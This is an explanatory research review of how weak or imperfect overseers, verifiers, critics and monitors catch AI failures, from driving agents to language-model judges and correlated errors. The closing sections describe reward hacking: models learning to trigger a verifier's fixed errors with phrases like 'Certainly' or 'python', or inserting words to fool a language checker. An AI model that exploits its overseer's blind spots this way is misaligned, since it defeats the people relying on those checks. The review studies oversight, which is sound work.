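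This cost function is very close to a failure detector, but Spencer and colleagues tested only how well the car drove. With a human expert, the car learned to take a corner without collisions, and it drove more smoothly than a car that learned only from the takeovers. In simulation, they also varied how readily the expert stepped in, and the best results came from an intermediate level. An overly eager expert prevented the car from making informative mistakes, and an overly passive one gave it hardly any feedback.

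In another driving game, however, the agent stopped improving early because the expert's inconsistent judgements had given similar-looking situations contradictory labels. Delay therefore has to be reasonably regular to be useful, since a fixed correction such as Sa and colleagues' 1.5 seconds cannot work for an overseer who sometimes reacts at once and sometimes after ten seconds. *MILE* (2025) models how an expert decides whether to intervene, instead of assuming a fixed rule.

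An overseer can also be lenient on purpose. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a teacher took over when the estimated reward for its own action exceeded that for the student's by at least a margin ε, or when the estimate was too uncertain. If the student tried to overtake a slow car that the teacher would have followed, the teacher let it continue as long as the manoeuvre looked promising. A teacher that intervened whenever the student's action differed from its own would have prevented the overtaking.

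Accepting an expected loss of up to ε at each step lowers the total reward by at most ε/(1 − γ), where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. With γ = 0.99, that is 100ε. In Xue and colleagues' driving simulations, the students outperformed mediocre teachers and had fewer accidents during training than students under two earlier intervention rules. The study did not train failure detectors, but a similar margin could let an overseer record more of an agent's behavior while limiting the expected loss.

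### When failures can run their course

An overseer can't let every failure run when failures do harm. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) studied agents that learned to play Atari games in which certain outcomes counted as catastrophes. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. To prevent these, a person watched for about four and a half hours and blocked each catastrophic action. A classifier then learned to imitate the blocks and took over.

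In two games, the agents caused no catastrophes. In the third, the rate of deaths fell by a factor of 50. In Pong, the classifier also stopped other agents from causing any catastrophes, including an agent trained to seek them. The classifiers worked even though a person had prevented every catastrophe in their training data.

Stopping early did little damage here because Saunders and colleagues had chosen catastrophes avoidable at the last moment. The person could wait until the agent proposed the fatal action, and the label then showed exactly what was wrong with it. In Pong, however, the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the agent loses the point. An overseer who steps in soon after such an error prevents the events that would have connected it to the loss.

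*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) suggests that when the set of dangerous actions is small, the overseer may have to stay until the agent has attempted each one once. An overseer who always steers the agent away before it gets that far would never see some of these attempts, so could never safely leave.

A simulator can let failures run to completion if it reproduces their causes. A robot simulator can show a robot dropping a lid, but a driving simulator without emergency vehicles can't show what happens when an agent ignores an ambulance. Saunders and colleagues add that accurate simulations of people are infeasible for many tasks, and that tasks involving people are often the most safety-critical.

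If someone can restore the situation just before an intervention, replay lets the agent continue in a copy where failure does no harm, much as altered demonstrations let a robot fail in a controlled setting. This is easier for a program working on a copy of some files than for a robot holding a wet sponge. EgoOddball proposes a controlled version in which researchers restart the robot from saved states and randomly either disturb it or only pretend to, without revealing the timing to the detector. Changing the images in an old recording tests what the detector relies on, but the robot can't react to the change.

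Where failures do little harm, an overseer can also let a random sample of the attempts it would otherwise stop continue. In the earlier example, the overseer wanted to stop 180 attempts. Suppose one in ten of these, chosen at random, is allowed to continue, and 9 of those 18 fail. Counting each of the 18 ten times gives 90 failures and 90 successes. Adding the 10 failures and 810 successes that the overseer would have left alone restores the true failure rate of 10 per cent. This method allows 9 extra failures, which may be acceptable for dropped lids but not for cars near pedestrians.

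## Weak judges and critics of language models

In the experiments so far, the agent's failures could be observed, as when a simulator recorded a fall or an operator saw a dropped lid. A language model's answer can be wrong without anyone noticing, and as models improve, they are more often stronger than their overseers. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems on work that the overseer could not do, or fully check, unaided. Much of it uses other models as overseers, including verifiers that accept or reject an output, judges that score or compare outputs, and critics that describe an output's flaws. If the Catcher result carried over, a weak or noisy overseer would sometimes find more errors than a strong one.

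### Weak and strong verifiers side by side

Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models check one another's answers, and also measured how well each verifier solved the same problems. On average, the better solvers were the better verifiers. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between solving ability and balanced accuracy in verification was above 0.9. Part of the reason is that a verifier tends to work out its own solution and compare it with the answer, so a mistake in that solution can make it reject a correct answer. On hard problems, verifiers had made such a mistake in 39 per cent of the cases where they rejected a correct answer.

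A weak verifier can match a strong one, but mainly where neither helps much. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong answers to math problems. The two did about equally well on very easy and very hard problems and on answers from strong generators, but in those cases filtering raised the share of correct answers by at most about 10 percentage points.

Models also seem to be poor verifiers of their own work. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a stronger model could choose well among a solver's attempts without seeing the right answer. When the solver checked itself, it was less than twice as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. If half the answers are right, its approval raises the probability that an answer is right from 50 per cent to at most 67 per cent.

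The clearest cases of a smaller verifier finding more errors come from a harder test. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from mathematics competitions. Annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 780 of them incorrect. A step counted as incorrect if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier mistake. These are the results for seven of the 29 verifiers:

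| Verifier | Missed failures | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 43% | 7% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 3% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67% | 12% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 3% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 2% | 82% |

(The last column follows from the error rates and the numbers of correct and incorrect steps.)

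Qwen2.5-14B missed fewer errors than the larger Qwen2.5-72B, and gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, missed fewer than Claude Sonnet 4. But Qwen2.5-14B and gpt-oss-20B also raised more false alarms, so they may simply have had a lower threshold for objecting. A rough calculation supports this. If a verifier's confidence follows bell curves of equal width for correct and incorrect steps, these error rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B, and 0.88 for gpt-oss-20B and 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4. In both pairs, the verifier that found more errors was no better at telling them apart from correct steps.

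A small model can also be the better live supervisor without being the better detector. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had five models watch recorded runs of agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. The agent then continued from there. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure. The score was the increase in the agent's success rate over repeating its original action, minus 5 points per intervention.

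DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, scored 27.5, close to the best score of 29.1. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best at diagnosing failed runs afterwards, came last with 18.1. Both models intervened in all 62 failing runs and in 3 of the 25 successful ones, so they were equally good at telling which runs needed help. They differed in how they intervened. GPT-6.1 Sol made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, in 81 per cent of its interventions on failing runs, compared with 41 to 48 per cent for the other four supervisors. It often did so early, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later.

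In none of these comparisons was the weaker overseer better at telling errors from correct work. The overseers were also the detectors, whereas the Catcher experiment compared two teachers of the same detector. A direct counterpart to that experiment would train one copy of a verifier on a weak judge's labels and another on a strong judge's labels, then count the natural errors each finds.

### Good objections and missed errors

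Other results seem much more favourable to weak overseers. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had eight models each write a question and a solution in 44 fields of mathematics. The other models answered the questions, and the model that wrote each question could critique any answer it thought was wrong. To measure how reliable the critics were, the researchers used the judgments of GPT-5.4, which was stronger than all eight models, as a proxy for the truth. GPT-5.4 judged only 15.7 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to be correct but agreed with 95.3 per cent of its critiques. Across the eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16 to 99 per cent, while agreement with their critiques ranged only from 88 to 96 per cent. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

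On Hard2Verify, by contrast, weak verifiers passed nearly every step. Gupta and Joshi report a similar tendency to accept elsewhere. For example, one verifier accepted 34 per cent of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16 per cent of right ones.

These findings are compatible because the agreement rate says little about missed failures. Let A be the agreement rate. If a critic and GPT-5.4 never agreed that an answer was fine, all their agreements were about errors, and the critic's F1-score would be

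2A/(1 + A).

For A = 0.953, the formula gives 0.976, the F1-score that Marro and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It fits the other seven models to within about 0.001. Almost all the critiques they counted must therefore have been objections, so 95.3 per cent is close to the critic's precision. Llama-3.3-70B would also look good if judged by precision alone. On Hard2Verify, 82 per cent of its alarms were right, but it missed 90 per cent of the errors.

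Judging by other figures in the study, GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have missed many flaws. Each model checked its own questions and solutions before the others saw them. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 43 of its 44, and other models then found flaws in 35 of those 43. (Models could revise their work after checking it, so this count leaves out any flaws that GPT-3.5 Turbo noticed and fixed.) No critic caught some of the wrong answers. When two models answered the same question and no critic had refuted either answer, the answers still contradicted each other in 15 to 18 per cent of the pairs that included GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with less than 1 per cent of pairs among the four strongest models.

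The two tasks also differ in difficulty. A critic in the first study needs only one flaw that can be checked without understanding the whole answer, such as a counterexample. A verifier on Hard2Verify must judge every step of a frontier model's solution, and a gap in the argument counts as an error. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input, and a fairly strong open verifier accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Such omissions are generally hard to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed chains of reasoning, missing premises were harder for both people and models to detect than contradictions or fabrications.

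Overseers that miss an error have often adopted the agent's view of the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) classifies the reasoning of judges and critics in debates about a proposed answer. When critics reached the right verdict, they had reasoned independently in at least 95 per cent of cases, for instance by tracing what a program would do. When they wrongly endorsed an answer, they had accepted the proposer's framing in 85 to 100 per cent of cases and checked the answer only against that. Judges who rejected a correct answer had instead done their own reasoning but made a mistake, such as deriving a slightly wrong rule.

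Judging an objection is easier than finding the error. Marro and colleagues had each of their eight models replace the human experts who settled disputed objections, and the models' ranking hardly changed, even with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. The judge had to consider only one claim and could read a debate about it, in which the defender had sometimes already admitted the mistake. A weak overseer can therefore be reliable if something else finds the errors.

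Pandit and colleagues also present limited evidence that checking is easier than solving. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own solutions, the share of steps they judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share they had got right. But a verifier that accepts every step judges correctly exactly those steps that the solver got right, so the result only shows that the models did better than accepting everything.

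### Outdoing a weak teacher

Weak overseers can also serve as teachers. In weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than its teacher. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model can correct its supervisor's errors and do well on examples where the supervisor is uncertain.

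Theoretical work has linked the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher. Let f(x) be the true value for an example x, w(x) the teacher's prediction and s(x) the student's. Suppose that the student chooses from a convex set of functions, meaning that any average of two functions in the set also belongs to it. Suppose also that the set contains f and that the student picks the function closest to w. Then w, s and f form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at s. Writing E for the average over examples, this gives

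E(w − f)² ≥ E(w − s)² + E(s − f)².

The student's error is therefore at most the teacher's error minus their disagreement. If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.16, the student's error is at most 0.09.

The functions that a neural network can represent don't generally form a convex set. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) connect the student's gain over its teacher to the expected disagreement between them without assuming convexity. In their analysis, a student is more likely to outperform its teacher if its predictions are close to an average over the teachers that could have supplied the labels. For squared errors, making the student larger can bring its predictions close to that average.

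Suppose each teacher's predictions are too high by 0.3 and contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each teacher's mean squared error is then 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. A student that averages out the random errors has a mean squared error of 0.09, and its mean squared disagreement with each teacher is 0.16, which equals the improvement. But its predictions are still too high by 0.3, because averaging can't remove an error that all the teachers share.

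*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) offers another explanation, in which the student has gained a hard, general skill from pretraining that the teacher cannot learn, and the teacher contributes an easier, specialised one. In the paper's mathematical model, a single training step on the teacher's imperfect labels is enough for the student to learn the easy skill while keeping the hard one. Too much training on those labels can make it forget the hard skill.

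The experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) point to the same danger. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Students larger than their teachers outperformed them only when the amount of teacher data was limited. With enough data, the students' error rose again until it matched their teachers'.

Weak-to-strong generalization requires only that a student outperform its weak teacher, even if it would have done better with an ideal one. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, a student trained on its labels 75 per cent, and the same student trained on correct labels 90 per cent. Training on the weak labels closes half of the gap between 60 and 90 per cent. The claim from Catcher is much stronger, because there the suboptimal teacher's detector outperformed the optimal teacher's.

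When a student outperforms its teacher, the teacher's disagreement is also a poor sign that the student is wrong. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the teacher is right 70 per cent of the time and the student 80 per cent, and they disagree on 20 per cent of the questions. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the student must be right and the teacher wrong on 15 per cent of all questions, and the reverse on 5 per cent. A detector that flagged every disagreement as a student error would be right only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for flagging answers at random. It would also miss three-quarters of the student's errors, because the teacher makes the same ones.

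### Errors planted on purpose

To train a critic, somebody has to know where the errors are, and natural errors are hard to label for the same reason that they are hard to catch. One solution is to plant them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this with code written by ChatGPT:

1. A paid programmer inserts a subtle bug and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
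2. The programmer checks that an existing critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. Models write several critiques of the altered code, and the programmer rates them, knowing where the bug is.
4. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and the critic then trains to earn a high predicted rating.

The resulting critic, CriticGPT, caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. By a rough extrapolation, a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining computation to catch as many bugs as CriticGPT.

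Some of this skill carried over to natural errors. When McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, it had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a comparable amount of training. A critic trained without the planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, according to automated ratings. The researchers suspect label quality was the reason, because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to refer to.

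The natural bugs were a lenient test, however, because a person had already caught every one. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that planted bugs are quite different from a model's natural errors. A less selective test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When the critic objected to one of these answers, a person who read the objection agreed 24 per cent of the time that the answer had a serious problem. Without a critique, a second rater marked down only 6 per cent of the answers rated flawless to the same degree. Some of this difference may come from the objection itself, which could make a reader stricter. The critic also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did.

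Later studies disagree about how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. *Aegis* (2025) planted 14 kinds of error in the work of teams of language-model agents, producing 9,533 faulty runs. It then compared numerical representations of the runs' meaning with those of two collections of real failures. The planted failures were about as far from a real collection as the two real collections were from each other. But this kind of comparison mostly reflects what a text is about, so planted errors could still be much easier to spot than natural ones.

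*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model that planted errors in mathematics tended to produce simple ones, such as misunderstanding a basic property of absolute values or using the wrong price range. Errors in complex problem-solving are usually more sophisticated.

Even realistic planted errors may not teach the desired skill. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on solutions with planted mistakes to teach them to correct their own. To check that the planted mistakes were realistic, researchers took 100 natural errors in multiplication and generated 10,000 planted errors at the same point in each calculation. Nearly all the natural errors appeared among the planted ones. The training still failed to produce self-correction, and poor coverage of natural errors probably doesn't explain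 why. However, the experiment only tested whether an agent would fix its own work, and the same data might still have helped a separate critic. The code verifier in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* did keep much of its accuracy on errors from unfamiliar sources.

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) explains why better tests of transfer can be difficult to build for verifiers that review several of an agent's planned actions at once. In existing recordings of natural errors, the agent saw the result of each action before choosing the next. If a verifier receives such a sequence as a plan, the later actions depend on results it can't see. This problem affected 83 to 100 per cent of plans with three or more actions, so the test no longer measured whether the verifier could detect errors.

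### Labels for single steps

Process reward models are verifiers that score each step of a solution. Labeling the steps by hand is slow. On Hard2Verify, grading one solution took an average of 90 minutes, and reviewing the grades took another 63. A common automatic method has a model continue from a step several times and labels the step as good if the continuations reach the right final answer. Pandit and colleagues point out that process reward models therefore measure whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

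For example, suppose a step counts as good if at least one of 8 continuations succeeds. If the model recovers from a wrong step 30 per cent of the time, that step gets a good label with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 per cent. If the model finishes a hard problem from a correct step only 5 per cent of the time, that step gets a bad label with probability 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent. With 64 continuations, the correct step gets a bad label only 4 per cent of the time, but the wrong step is practically certain to get a good one.

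In principle, a weaker model could label wrong steps more accurately because it would recover from them less often. If it recovered only 5 per cent of the time, 8 continuations would have a 34 per cent chance of giving the wrong step a good label, instead of 94 per cent. A detector trained on these labels might miss fewer errors, but the weaker model would also leave more hard problems unfinished and so mislabel more correct steps.

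The process reward models that Pandit and colleagues tested did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B missed 78 per cent of the incorrect steps. Its score for finding the first error in a solution was 37.3 out of 100, compared with 78.3 on an older test with easier problems and weaker generators. The much smaller UniversalPRM-7B missed only 52 per cent of incorrect steps but flagged 20 per cent of the correct ones. The models differ in size, starting point and training data, so these scores don't show how much of the weakness comes from automatic labels. Isolating the effect of the labels would require training two copies of the same model on the same solutions, one with automatic labels and the other with human ones.

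Another way to get better labels from a weak labeller is to give it the correct solution, as Yang and colleagues did with the small model that wrote their critiques. This isn't always enough. One critic described in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* had a reference solution but still failed to identify the first wrong step in an attempt at a trigonometry problem. The researchers discarded its critique after testing the proposed correction, which led to a conflicting final answer.

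### Checks that stay silent

Overseers often depend on a visible sign that something is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made the tests fail. When the code passed the tests, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it.

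An agent can be good at a task and still be poor at noticing that it has begun to fail. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied agents that write a program to do a task and improve it over several rounds, after which the program runs without the agent. In some versions, the agent also had to write checks of the assumptions its program relied on. Cao and colleagues changed something in the environment, such as what an action does, and counted the program as failing if it kept less than half of its original score. A check missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the program's runs.

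They compared the checks written by Codex, a coding agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, with two simpler detectors. An outcome rule raised an alarm if the number of successes in a run fell below half the usual average. A general monitor learned the normal ranges of recorded quantities and raised an alarm when a run left them. These are the shares of failures that each one missed:

| Task | Codex's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
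|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 52% | 7% | 5% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Adjusting computing capacity | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld (daily reports from apps) | 89% | not available | 61% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The result for Craftax rests on only eight failures. The general monitor had low miss rates, but it raised alarms for at least 40 per cent of the programs that still worked after a change, compared with at most 11 per cent for the outcome rule. A single line of code was therefore a much better detector than a capable agent's checks, at least where the program could detect its own success.

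Codex could fix most of the failures that its checks had missed. When Cao and colleagues called it again without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 such failures in Seaquest, all 37 in the capacity task and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs without any checks. The checks missed failures mostly because they didn't test the right quantities. Adding 32 randomly chosen relations between recorded quantities to the checks removed most of the misses.

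Under the standard instructions, weaker agents wrote checks that missed about as many failures as Codex's. In the capacity task, the checks by six other models missed 65 per cent of failures, compared with 64 for Codex's. In AppWorld, the checks by three open models missed 82 per cent, compared with 89 for Codex's. That difference is well within the margin of error. The open models' checks also raised alarms for 16 per cent of the programs that still worked, while Codex's raised none.

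The difference in ability appeared once the agents knew what the checks were for. Cao and colleagues told them that only a broken check would call them back. With new programs, Codex's miss rate fell from 69 to 6 per cent in Seaquest and from 95 to 0 per cent in AppWorld. The three open models still missed between 84 and 100 per cent.

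## Systematic errors and agents that learn to exploit them

In Catcher, the suboptimal teacher produced the better detector under four favourable conditions. The teacher could see whether a fruit was bad, which the agent could not. The teacher never made the mistakes that the detector was supposed to find. The agent stayed the same while the detector learned. The simulator knew the true outcome of every move, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues could check the detector's alarms. Most of the other favourable results also rely on some of these conditions. An overseer of a capable language model may have none of the four.

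### A teacher that cannot see the danger

In Catcher, the detector learns from the extra disagreement between the suboptimal teacher and the agent in blind spots. Now suppose that the teacher overlooks a share m of the bad fruits and treats them as good. If a fruit is good with probability p, the rough calculation from the game's rules gives a mismatch rate in a blind spot of

2p/3 + (1 − p)·[(1 − m) + 2m/3],

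which exceeds the safe rate of 2/3 by (1 − p)(1 − m)/3.

With p = 0.5, the gap is 0.17 if the teacher notices every bad fruit and 0.08 if it notices half of them. Halving the gap means the detector needs about four times as many labels to find it. If the teacher notices no bad fruits, there is no gap, and more labels don't help.

The formula assumes that the teacher overlooks bad fruits at random, but real oversights tend to have a pattern. A teacher might overlook every bad fruit near the right edge of the screen and none elsewhere. The gap would then disappear at the edge and stay at 0.17 everywhere else. The detector would still work on most of the screen, so its average score would barely show that it never raises an alarm at the edge for the right reason.

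### When two overseers miss the same failures

A second overseer may catch failures the first one misses. Suppose an agent fails 1,000 times and each of two overseers misses 200 of the failures. If their errors are independent, the second overseer misses a fifth of the 200 that the first missed, so 40 failures (4 per cent) escape both. If they miss the same failures, all 200 (20 per cent) escape both. Testing each overseer separately would give the same score in both cases.

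Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the overseers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the failures, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that escapes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, which equals 4 per cent at ρ = 0, 20 per cent at ρ = 1, and zero at ρ = −0.25, where the overseers' gaps don't overlap.

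The formula also shows how an overseer that misses more failures can be the better choice. Suppose the first overseer misses 20 per cent of failures and there are two candidates for the second. One candidate misses 10 per cent, but the first overseer misses all of those as well, so the pair misses 10 per cent. The other candidate misses 30 per cent, independently of the first overseer, so the pair misses 6 per cent. This advantage requires errors that are close to independent, but it does not depend on label patterns or coverage.

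Language models' errors are not independent, and the overlap seems to grow as models improve. Measuring it takes some care, because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance alone. A common measure therefore subtracts the chance rate:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agreed in this sense on 91 per cent of questions, they would score 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was. They found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable.

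They also found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41). All nine judges still showed this preference after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports more overlap between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. (These figures compare the sizes of forecasting errors, so they can't go straight into the formula for missed failures.)

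Larger panels don't solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. If every pair of judges has the same correlation ρ, n judges count as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Nine judges count as two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation no panel, however large, would count as more than about 2.3.

Gorbett and colleagues measured shared misses by having 15 open models from five families judge whether claims were true, then counting the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. They adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted equally many claims. Both models in a pair then accepted 13.3 per cent of the false claims according to their answers, and 9.1 per cent according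 to their probes. The probes shared fewer misses because they were more accurate, even though their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

Pairing models from different families helped very little. It lowered the correlation between probes of one kind from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The effect is small because, under the formula, the same drop in correlation would reduce shared misses by only 1.6 percentage points in the example with two overseers. Accuracy matters more at these levels, so the hypothetical candidate that misses 30 per cent of failures independently may be hard to find among current models.

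The more accurate probes were also better at finding the shared errors, as one would ordinarily expect. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector specifically to pick out false claims that both probes had accepted, and it reached an AUROC of 0.82. Probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90 on the same task.

### A checker that passes on the teacher's errors

*What to Practice and What to Trust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a shared blind spot affects an image generator that learns from a teacher. The student model trained on a teacher model's pictures after an automatic checker had discarded the ones it marked as wrong. For an instruction such as "a cup on top of a box", the checker compared only the positions of the two objects, so it also accepted a cup that floated above the box.

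The teacher often drew such pictures because its developers had trained it with a reward based on the same kind of rule. On 200 prompts about touching objects, the teacher scored 77.3, while the model it was built from scored 94.0.

Wang and colleagues trained students on "on top of" pictures from either a teacher or the original model, filtered by one of two checkers. The second checker used a vision-language model to confirm that the objects touched. Students trained on the teacher's pictures scored 84.2 on the contact prompts with the original checker and 89.9 with the second. The choice of checker made almost no difference for pictures from the original model, which rarely drew floating objects. Another teacher that rarely drew floating objects also produced good students with the original checker.

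The researchers then replaced more and more of the correct pictures with floating ones that the original checker had accepted. The students' score fell from 89.9 to 84.1, then 81.8, and finally 76.1, when floating pictures were still only 9.8 per cent of the training set. Their score on a separate test of positions and counting changed by at most one point, so a general test would not have revealed the damage.

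The original checker helped overall. On that separate test, filtering raised the students' score from 84.8 to 90.5, above the teacher's 85.4. The checker removed the errors it could detect but let through those it shared with the teacher. Wang and colleagues measured what the students drew and did not train a failure detector. A detector trained on the checker's verdicts would have received the same false labels.

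### Random errors in a reward

The teacher in this experiment shared the checker's blind spot because it had been trained to satisfy a similar rule. A language model can likewise learn its overseer's errors whenever the overseer's verdicts serve as rewards.

In this kind of training, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. Suppose the verifier misses a share m of wrong answers and raises false alarms on a share f of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − f and a wrong one earns m. The difference is

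J = 1 − m − f,

the same factor that preserves the ranking in the theory of noisy labels. As long as J is positive, right answers earn more on average and training pushes the model in the right direction, only more weakly.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this by training Qwen3 8B to write short programs. Their verifier ran each program on three tests. In the main experiment, each time a question came up, they randomly chose, with a set probability, whether to reverse the verdicts on the whole group of answers to it. A reversed group trains the model in the wrong direction. If 30 per cent of groups are reversed, the average training signal still points in the right direction, at 40 per cent of its normal strength.

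Without errors, the model's average score was 0.890. The score stayed within 1 percentage point of that with up to 20 per cent of groups reversed, was 2 points lower at 30 per cent, and dropped substantially from 40 per cent upwards. The title somewhat overstates these results, since the confidence interval at 20 per cent allows a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing verdicts on individual answers also lowered the score more than reversing whole groups. When 10 per cent of answers had their verdicts reversed individually, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 with whole groups reversed and 0.900 without errors.

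A verifier that is good enough for training may still be a poor detector. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tested the same faulty verifier as a reward for training a small model on school mathematics and as a filter for picking one of 32 finished answers. With 10 per cent of verdicts reversed at random, training kept 91 per cent of its normal gain in one run and 106 per cent in another, while filtering kept only 57 per cent.

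This is because training averages over thousands of verdicts, while a filter relies on a few. If only one of the 32 answers is right, a verifier with this error rate will accept about three wrong answers along with it. The tolerance that Plesner and colleagues found therefore applies to the agents being trained, and is little evidence of how well the verifier would catch failures in use.

Hou also tried a verifier that checked only the format of an answer. In two runs, training with this verifier kept 30 and 16 per cent of its gain, while filtering was hardly better than picking an answer at random. The model learned to produce the right format almost every time, since that was all the verifier rewarded.

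### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

A format checker always makes the same mistake, so an agent can learn to exploit it. Suppose a model gets 20 per cent of its answers right, and the verifier accepts correct answers but also any answer that contains a certain phrase. The phrase appears in 1 per cent of answers, so at first the verifier accepts only about 1 per cent of the wrong ones. But including the phrase always earns the reward, which the model otherwise gets only one time in five.

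If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer in proportion to its average reward, the odds of the phrase appearing grow fivefold per round. Its share of answers rises from 1 per cent to 5, 20, 56 and then 86 per cent. (This example ignores that a real model would also be learning to answer correctly.) If the verifier missed the same 1 per cent at random, the model would have no pattern to learn.

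*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested such errors in a controlled setting. Two models learned to add and subtract long decimal numbers, and the researchers built specific flaws into an otherwise perfect verifier.

| Flaw in the verifier | What happened |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
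| Rejects right answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Accuracy stopped rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stopped rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapsed |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6 per cent with a perfect verifier, 64.3 per cent with the "Certainly" flaw and 0.6 per cent with the "python" flaw. They also found that one of the models finished with lower accuracy when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers.

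False alarms did less harm because a model can learn to avoid them and still improve. When the verifier rejected everything in English, one model switched to Chinese. The other inserted repetitive words that caused the program that checked the language to misidentify it. Missed failures are worse because once the model triggers them every time, all its answers earn the same reward and it has nothing to learn from.

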